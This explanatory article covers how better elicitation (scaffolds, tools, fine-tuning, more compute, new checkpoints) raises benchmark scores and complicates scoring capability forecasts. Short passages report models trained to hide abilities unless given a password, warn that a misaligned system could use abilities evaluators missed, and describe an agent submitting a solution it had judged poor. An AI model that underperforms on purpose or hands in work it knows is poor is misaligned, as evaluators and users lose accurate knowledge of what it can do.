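# Scoring predictions of AI capability when better elicitation keeps raising the result

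## What a capability prediction is scored against

A capability prediction is a forecast of what an AI model will be able to do, such as pass an exam, fix a certain share of software bugs, or finish a job that takes a person a full day. Forecasters usually check these predictions against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of grading the answers. This check is complicated because one model can have several scores on the same benchmark.

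Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. It fixed about 33% of them with a deliberately simple scaffold, which is the program around a model that feeds it prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The best public scaffold that they knew to use the same model had reached 62.2%. It came from CodeStory, a company that makes a programming assistant, and the AI Agent Index's *Aide* entry also lists Sonnet 3.5 as the model behind the result. A prediction that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fix more than half of the bugs would be wrong by the 33% figure and right by the 62.2% figure, though neither figure is a mistake.

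Other testers' scores fell in between. A Princeton leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified* lists the October 2024 version of the model at 38%. Anthropic reported 49% and expected outside developers to improve on that quickly. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, a university research group, reached 57.4% with a system that uses more computing power on each bug.

### From training to a first score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, change as it learns from its mistakes. Post-training is any training after that main run, such as more practice on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards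 good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Then they combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, and release it. The model's release score is its results on tests run before or at release.

Developers keep changing a product after release, and they may publish several checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, under one name. Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another in October. With the simple scaffold of Pimpale and colleagues, the June checkpoint fixed 26.9% of the bugs and the October checkpoint fixed 33.1%. Pimpale and colleagues do not state which checkpoint produced the 62.2%, so part of the gap between the two headline figures could in principle come from the weights rather than the scaffold.

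A language model only produces output such as text. To fix a bug, it needs a scaffold that writes its prompts, turns its output into actions on a computer and puts the result of each action into the next prompt. Anthropic calls the model and scaffold together an agent, and SWE-bench measures agents. For each bug, the agent receives a copy of the project from just before a human fixed the problem. It edits the code without seeing the automatic checks that came with the human fix, and a grader then runs those checks.

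Pimpale and colleagues gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or two million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's own scaffold was also simple, with one prompt and two tools, but it let the model run until it submitted an answer or filled its working memory. Some bugs took more than 100 turns.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or more computing at run time. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the best score it could reach with methods a tester could plausibly use. If the same checkpoint produced both the 33% and 62.2% scores, the gap for the 33% result is at least 29 percentage points. It may be larger, since nobody has shown that 62.2% was the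 most the model could do.

### One question, three quantities

The question "Will the model pass 50%?" can refer to the model's score under one named test procedure, its best published score by some date, or its capability ceiling.

A benchmark score depends on many details of the test procedure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page specifies the prompt, the tools and a simple loop in which the model takes one action and then sees the output. The model gets at most two million tokens of new input and output and has no network access. Epoch uses 484 of the 500 bugs because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and re-ran key models, whose scores rose significantly. A prediction about "the Epoch score" is therefore ambiguous without a version number.

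Some measures exist only as the output of a procedure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. At METR, an organisation that tests AI models, they assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and let each agent try every task about eight times. They then fitted a curve:

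p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. The horizon h is measured for a model with a particular scaffold on particular tasks, though Kwa and colleagues plot it against the model's release date.

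The best published score is the highest valid result anyone has reported, for a given model or for any model, by a stated date. It depends on who has tried to get a high score. Ganhotra (2024) found in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that by 28 December 2024 Anthropic's own October entry was ninth on the public leaderboard, while an open-source scaffold on the same model was third. On a less popular benchmark, few people may have tried hard. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. They found much less difference between the two on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and thought this was probably because far less effort had gone into that benchmark.

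The question also needs a rule for results that combine several systems. The Stanford group reached 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified by choosing among the edits of several top submissions. Such a result can count towards the best score of any system, but it is hard to credit to one model.

The capability ceiling is the highest score a given model could reach under a stated set of permitted methods and costs. People can only estimate it. The limits are necessary because without them a tester could train the model on the benchmark's answers and score 100%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the limit for dangerous capabilities at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but says there will always be some further way to improve a model, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. That limit suits the risk of misuse, but *What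 AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had found, which would call for a wider set of permitted methods.

For a given checkpoint and benchmark, a published score under a named procedure cannot exceed the best published score. The best published score cannot exceed the ceiling, provided the ceiling allows the method that produced that score.

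Some researchers don't accept that "capability" should mean a ceiling. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, which is much closer to a score under a named procedure. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats capability as something people elicit rather than an intrinsic property of the weights. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observe that the field built a practice of capability testing without examining the concept. Forecasters don't have to settle this, but they do have to say which quantity they are predicting.

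Testers have begun to make the distinction explicit. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (another word for scaffold) and 99.9% with a harness that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize now reports both scores, the first to compare models on equal terms and the second to show how well a model does with its maker's own features. News coverage mixed the two up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a popular comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to two different harnesses, and acknowledged that TNW had printed it too. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness,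 on which Astra scored 62.7%.

Academic papers often don't name the procedure behind a result. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 publications that evaluate language models. Many recent models can reason in writing before they answer, and users can often turn this reasoning on or off. Among the papers on such models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed the setting. *Frontier Lag* also estimates that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. A judge who settles a prediction from an abstract that omits the setting and generalizes about "AI" cannot tell what the number measured.

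### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

If a model fixes a bug and the grading is sound, the model can fix that bug with that scaffold. If it fails, the cause may be the model or almost any other part of the test setup. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a single failed item may come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer. Anthropic's staff reviewed failed SWE-bench tasks and found cases in which the model had behaved correctly and the test environment was at fault.

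Whole scores can be lowered in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own later runs on Astra support the same conclusion.

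Passing a test can be stronger evidence about a capability than failing it. In an invented example, a tester thinks a model is 50% likely to have a capability. The test's missed-detection rate, the probability that it reports a capability as absent when the model has it, is 40%. Another 5% of models without the capability pass anyway, by luck or because answers leaked into their training data. After a pass, the probability that the model has the capability rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.025), about 92%. After a failure, it falls only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.475), about 30%. Better elicitation makes a failure more informative. With a missed-detection rate of 10%, a failure would lower the probability to about 10%. But testers seldom know this rate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that no principled method exists for telling whether a test has drawn out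 everything a model can do.

Passes can also mislead. Epoch AI has estimated that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in real work. This gap runs in the opposite direction from the elicitation gap. A pass is good evidence that a model can do the benchmark's tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can do the job those tasks are meant to represent.

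New results can raise the best published score but cannot lower it. The score falls only if someone withdraws the top result, for example because the agent had read the human fix in the project's later history. Epoch AI deletes that history before each run to prevent this. So on this measure, a claim that a model can pass 50% may become right over time but rarely becomes wrong, and the reverse is true of a claim that it cannot.

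If a prediction is about the best score published by 31 December, later results do not count, even when they come from the same model weights. After that date, only a withdrawal or correction can change the answer, even if the model turns out to be capable of much more.

### Resolution and the Brier score

Forecasters score a prediction against its resolution, the decision on what actually happened. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever the outcome.

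Suppose Ana gave a 70% chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would exceed 50% on SWE-bench Verified, and Ben gave 20%. If the judge uses the 33% result to resolve the question, Ana scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and Ben scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the judge uses the 62.2% result, Ana scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Ben scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster's track record is their scores over many resolved predictions. Suppose Ana and Ben each averaged 0.15 on nine other questions.

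| | Resolved on 33% | Resolved on 62.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, this question | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Ben, this question | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Ana, average of ten | 0.184 | 0.144 |
| Ben, average of ten | 0.139 | 0.199 |

One resolution out of ten decides which of them looks like the better forecaster, although neither changed a single probability.

Anyone who keeps such records therefore has to decide whether to score a prediction at release, when the answer comes quickly but testers have barely started, or later, when they have had time to learn how to use the model. Early scoring can bias the records, because weak elicitation nearly always pushes models' scores down. Bad luck on single questions tends to even out over a long track record, but this bias does not, so a forecaster like Ben could get credit year after year for expecting too little.

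## Where later gains come from

People can raise a model's score after release without repeating its main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to do this and sorts them into five types: prompting, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Testers can also allow far more computing per task, and developers can publish new checkpoints.

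### Putting different gains on one scale

Ten extra points on a maths benchmark may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten extra points on a knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model that took training compute C.
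2. Apply the technique and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute the model would have needed to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published experiments, looking for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. One case comes from a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Cobbe's group took two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with about 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (individual weights), and fine-tuned them to solve such problems. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model as a verifier, which estimates how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. In the test, the model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one. The small model with a verifier scored higher than the large model without one.

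Both versions had trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26. (Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29, but 26 fits the 6.7 billion parameters they give elsewhere for a small GPT-3.) Because the small model scored higher, the compute-equivalent gain is more than 26. To train the verifier, Cobbe's group ran it over 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, at about 200 tokens a solution, for a total of 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the original 300 billion. The larger increase in computing came at run time, when writing and rating 100 solutions took about 200 times the usual amount.

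Where no such pair of models exists, Davidson and colleagues fit a line to scores against the logarithm of training compute. In a later experiment, Lightman and colleagues improved a verifier by having people check every step of its training solutions, and the score rose by about 8 points. A model with 200 times as much training compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the improvement is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

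This method gives strange results when bigger models barely outperform smaller ones on a benchmark, because even a small improvement then counts as a huge multiple. One fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million times, and Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. The measure is also meaningless for tasks that a bare language model cannot attempt, such as running code.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

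The easiest change is to the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows the model a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes its own steps before it answers. This helps with problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic, because the model can build on what it has already written. On GSM8K, it improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion version, which has about nine times as many parameters.

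Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models and found much smaller gains, between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model scored below the smaller one, so the calculation gave no usable figure. They suggest the gains were smaller because the newer tests contained less maths and because PaLM's largest version had too little training for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was.

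Tools do work that a model does badly by itself. Schick and colleagues fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on facts, maths and questions about dates. It hardly improved on translation, even with the translator. A forecaster who expects tools to raise a score therefore needs to know which of the benchmark's tasks they would help with.

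A scaffold can divide a job into parts, store notes and send the model back to a step that failed. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), published by Zhou and colleagues in October 2023, has a model propose several next steps, tries them out, and continues from the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than its successor, GPT-4, did with a simple prompt.

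A scaffold can help without giving the model new information. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared a general agent with a more specialised one on game tasks. The general agent could organise its notes in any way, while the specialised agent's scaffold organised them by level and attempt and required a written account of the game. The specialised agent did better, possibly because of these fixed procedures rather than extra facts, but the comparison could not show which procedure mattered most.

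Stronger models can now write scaffolds for weaker ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the best scaffold raised a weaker model's score from about 0.49 to 0.91 on tasks about what other people believe or intend. If this works more widely, each new generation of models could raise older models' scores again.

The evidence is less clear on how much scaffolds will help the strongest models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested coding agents on machine-learning tasks and found that adding planners, search trees or teams of workers brought little benefit and often lowered scores. It suggests this is because developers now train models to do what scaffolds once did, such as choosing what to try next and recovering from a failed step. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants and found that the same model's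 score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. The most capable Anthropic model in the test gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. The two papers used different tasks, so both results could hold, but they give little reason to assume that scaffolding gains shrink as models improve.

### More answers, new data and bigger budgets

A model may solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others. Giving it many attempts raises its score if the tester can pick out a correct one, for example with a verifier, automatic checks or a vote for the most common answer. In experiments with AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, a 300-million-parameter model with a million attempts per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 attempts, though the larger model had used about 100 times more training compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that simple methods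 such as voting are one-time gains, because there may not be a much better way to choose an answer. They see more room for improvement in tools, scaffolds and training data.

Some later gains come from fine-tuning a model on new data, which changes its weights. Ordinary text cleaning often strips mathematical symbols out of scientific papers, but Lewkowycz and colleagues kept the symbols and fine-tuned PaLM on 118 gigabytes of this text. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Minerva, then beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the two hardest of four maths and science benchmarks. The fine-tuning took about 10% as much compute as pre-training, more one-time compute than any other method in the survey.

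Testers can also give a model more compute on each task. If a model reaches its token limit before finishing, the attempt counts as a failure even if the model was close to an answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on five benchmarks to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. Their simple scaffold summarized older messages when the record grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. Compared with the usual budgets, models gained about 12 points on average on FrontierMath (expert maths problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), but less than half a point on SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks). The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

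Some of the improvement came from help that a user would rarely have. In one version of the test, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 points without it. Even without feedback, the test counted a task as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

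Users pay for run-time computing on every task, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that the price of a fixed level of capability falls fast. An amount of run-time computing that few people would pay for when a model is released may be in ordinary use a year or two later.

### New checkpoints from the developer

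A developer can keep training a model it has already released. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. "Claude 3.6" is an informal name for the October 2024 checkpoint of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newsletter also describes how its writer's team raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged.

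Interconnects argues that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. On this view, a new checkpoint is a kind of elicitation. Interconnects also accepts that further training sometimes teaches new skills. It is hard to tell whether a skill is new, because the pre-training data is so large that nobody can easily check what the model learned from it. This makes "the model could already do it" a poor test for settling a prediction.

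### The 2023 estimate and what has changed

Davidson and colleagues concluded that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, shortens this to 5 to 20 times more compute at under 1% of the cost.

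| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Run-time cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS scaffold | over 10 on HumanEval | none | 80 |
| Verifier | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Minerva's fine-tuning data | about 5 on science, over 67 on maths | 10% | 1 |

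The 1% figure excludes run-time computing and human labour. Lightman's group needed people to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each. The reported gains are probably also larger than those on a typical task, because researchers tend to publish results on benchmarks where their technique does well.

Developers have since built some of these techniques into the models themselves. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fitted a curve between training compute and score for OpenAI's models. Based on that curve, GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on a set of hard science questions. Across several models and three benchmarks, the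 estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The extra training most likely added less than 20% to the compute. In the Claude models, roughly half the gain came from the training and half from longer reasoning at run time. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models share the same pre-training.

The gain from reasoning was also broader than most of those in the 2023 survey. Only about 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Adding chain-of-thought prompting to a reasoning model should now help less, since the model already reasons in writing.

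Post-training has also become more expensive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a massive shift from ever-larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Epoch AI predicted in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI's next flagship would probably use more training compute once the company had learned to scale up post-training. The figure of under 1% therefore describes fine-tuning in papers published up to 2023 and is a poor guide to what a developer now spends on a new checkpoint.

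### An attempt to forecast the gains

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn such estimates into a trend. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, and wanted to know how capable a stolen or openly released model might become as people kept improving the system around it.

They listed 19 techniques from 2020 to 2023 and adjusted each gain for an imagined average task. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, they cut the gain from 20 on answering questions to 8, because browsing would help with only some kinds of task. They multiplied the gains of techniques of the same type, raising the smaller number to a power between 0 and 1 to allow for overlap. For example, multiplying by Toolformer's 7, raised to the power 0.3, took the total for tools from 9 to 16. At least one entry doesn't follow this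 rule. The total for training data rises from 30 to 134 when they add a technique with a power of zero, which should have left it at 30.

To join the five types, they sorted the totals from highest to lowest and applied a formula:

G = C₀ · C₁^M · C₂^(M²) · C₃^(M³) · C₄^(M⁴)

C₀ is the highest total, and M is a constant that shrinks the contribution of each additional type. They set M at 0.6. By October 2023 the totals in their table were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula combines into a gain of about 45,000. Lifland and colleagues considered any M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible. The same totals give about 1,200 with M at 0.3 and about 2.4 million with M at 0.8.

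Their trend line rose tenfold a year with M at 0.6, and between about 4-fold and 40-fold a year across the range of M values. They asked readers not to take the figure too seriously, calling M arbitrary, their judgements of overlap highly subjective, and many of their other inputs quick educated guesses. An enhancement could cost at most 10% of the original training cost and 100 times the run-time cost, limits they called "very arbitrary". They also expected gains for any one model to flatten out. For example, they thought it practically impossible to improve GPT-2, a 2019 model, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming.

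They concluded that the data were insufficient and that experiments were needed, above all on how well techniques combine. They also suggested that future work should mostly forecast benchmark scores directly. The second suggestion is more useful for predicting a score, because a gain of 45,000 in training compute doesn't translate into a percentage on any particular test.

### Why release tests miss these gains

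Some later gains come from techniques that didn't exist when the model was released. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval. LATS, a technique published seven months later, raised the same model's score to 94%.

Other techniques exist, but testers lack the time or money to use them. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt, or up to 30 billion tokens per model. The extra budget hardly raised the scores. Testers with a few weeks before a launch can't know in advance which benchmark scores such a large budget will raise.

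Evaluators may also receive an unfinished model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks, so a forecaster who relied on the first evaluation would have missed this result.

Faults in the test setup can lower scores too, as with the harness that discarded a model's reasoning in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 runs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also lists refusals and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, as causes. If a model refuses a task because of its safety training, the test doesn't show whether it could have done it. People can fix such problems by hand in a small test, but not across hundreds of tasks. A small test is often enough to show that something is possible, since large samples are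 needed only to measure average performance.

Tests built for earlier models can understate what newer ones can do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at fairly small budgets, while later models generally kept improving as the budget rose. A budget that was generous for the older models would therefore make progress between generations look slower than it was.

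A model might also underperform on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to hide abilities unless given a password. In those experiments, fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the hidden abilities.

### When it still counts as the same model

A prediction about a named model needs a rule for which of these changes it covers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) draws a formal line between weights, written θ, and the scaffold, written Σ, which includes the prompt. A scaffolding improvement changes Σ and leaves the weights as they were:

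θₜ₊₁ = θₜ

By this test, a new prompt, a new scaffold or a larger run-time budget doesn't change the model. A verifier is harder to classify, because the model that writes the answers stays the same but the system gains a second, fine-tuned copy of it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but testers use it to find out what the model can do, and the definition of elicitation includes it. A question can allow fine-tuning up to a stated limit. Lifland and colleagues' 10% limit would allow nearly all the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey. Under that limit, it would be unclear whether o1 counts as an improved GPT-4o, because Epoch AI estimates the extra compute at under 20%, so the actual figure could be above or below 10%.

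Outsiders also seldom know which products share a pre-training run. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, while Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1. If a scoring rule treated all models built on one pre-training run as the same model, judges would have to settle such disputes without evidence. Developers' names for their models are no more reliable, since two different versions were both called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

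| Change | Weights | Counts towards a prediction about the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt or larger run-time budget | Same | Yes, unless the question fixes the test procedure |
| New tool or scaffold | Same | Yes, unless the question fixes the test procedure |
| Fine-tuning by a tester | Changed | Only if the question allows it, with a limit on cost |
| New checkpoint from the developer | Changed | No, unless the question covers every version sold under the name |

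A question that names the checkpoint and the permitted changes avoids most arguments about which results count. "Will Claude 3.5 Sonnet pass 50%?" specifies neither, so a clearer question would be "Will the October 2024 checkpoint pass 50% with any scaffold and no fine-tuning?"

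## How much better elicitation has raised scores

The cleanest way to measure the effect of elicitation is to change only the setup and keep the model and tasks the same. The two headline scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified don't meet this standard, because different teams produced them, possibly with different checkpoints. Other comparisons come closer, and their results range from no measurable effect to a difference of about 60 percentage points for the same model.

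### Post-training and scaffolds on the same tasks

In March 2024, METR compared the gains from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 with those from METR's own scaffolds. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, answering hard science questions with web access and making rough numerical estimates. Its engineers had not used these tasks while developing their agents, so they couldn't have tuned a scaffold to them.

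METR began with a basic scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. With it, the base model (the network straight out of pre-training) completed 5% ± 2% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% ± 6%. METR puts the gain at 26 points (the rounded scores differ by 25). Switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced a similar gain.

The engineers then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold in three stages. First, they adopted OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls. They then added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. Finally, they had the model propose eight actions at each step and fine-tuned a copy of it on 8,947 human ratings to pick one. The score rose to 38%, again with a margin of 6 points.

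METR calls this 8-point gain not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real gain. If the two margins were independent, the margin on the difference would be √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the data would fit anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points. A paired calculation could give a narrower range, because both agents attempted the same tasks. More run-time computing would probably not have raised scores, which had levelled off by the limit of 500,000 tokens per task.

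Changing the scaffold could also lower scores. METR tried the same model with two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again). Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold.

METR gives reasons why its numbers could be too high or too low. Its staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and more work would have shrunk the 26-point gap. They kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one of the tasks they tried, which favours tasks on which agents of that period differed. But they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and they left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. They expected substantial room for improvement. The test therefore shows that an outside team with limited access gained less from scaffolds than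 OpenAI had already gained from post-training, but not how much a better-equipped team could have gained.

### The developers' own scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have since built programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, and optimised them for their own models. In February 2026, METR checked whether its plainer scaffolds were lowering models' scores. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no maximum.

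METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals to select the one that goes ahead. Codex is a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but the model can start extra copies of itself to search code or plan. Claude Code and Codex, the two commercial scaffolds, also have much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list.

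To test whether the differences were larger than chance, METR used bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating both horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, the plainer scaffold, but the difference is not statistically significant.

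The researcher looked for faults that might have held the commercial scaffolds back. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and the researcher corrected those scores. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also still seemed to be improving when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens, but rerunning it with a limit of 32 million barely changed the horizon.

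Some failures occurred because Claude Code and Codex are designed mainly for a person who checks in on the work, and nobody checks in during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed its checklist to the last step, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much Claude Code helps a programmer who works with it interactively.

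In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Each commercial scaffold was compared with the better of METR's two for its model, which also made the comparison more demanding. Earlier trials with three other models had also shown no major improvement. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do better there than GPT-5 did. This was not tested, but the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

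### Planning steps and different tools

Larger effects appear in tests of general assistants. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant can answer only by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. Its author published the hypotheses and method before collecting data, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

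The three scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-actor-rater design and a plan-first design. In the second, a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh session. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst scaffold on Level 2.

| Model | All runs | Without runs that hit a software fault |
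|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read, which ended the run. Around a fifth of Opus 4.7's Level 2 runs with the two planning scaffolds never finished, mostly for this reason. Counting those runs as wrong understates the scaffolds' performance, but dropping them may overstate it, because the fault arose when the model was fetching web pages, and questions that need many pages may be harder than average. For Opus 4.7, 28 points is best read as the top of a range that starts at 14.

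ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser and no text editor, while both planning scaffolds had the same search tool and editor. Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater design, so the 28-point gap combines the effect of planning with the effect of different tools. For Opus 4.7, the two planning scaffolds had nearly equal estimated advantages over ReAct, at 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). The tools, rather than the way of planning, could therefore explain much of the gap.

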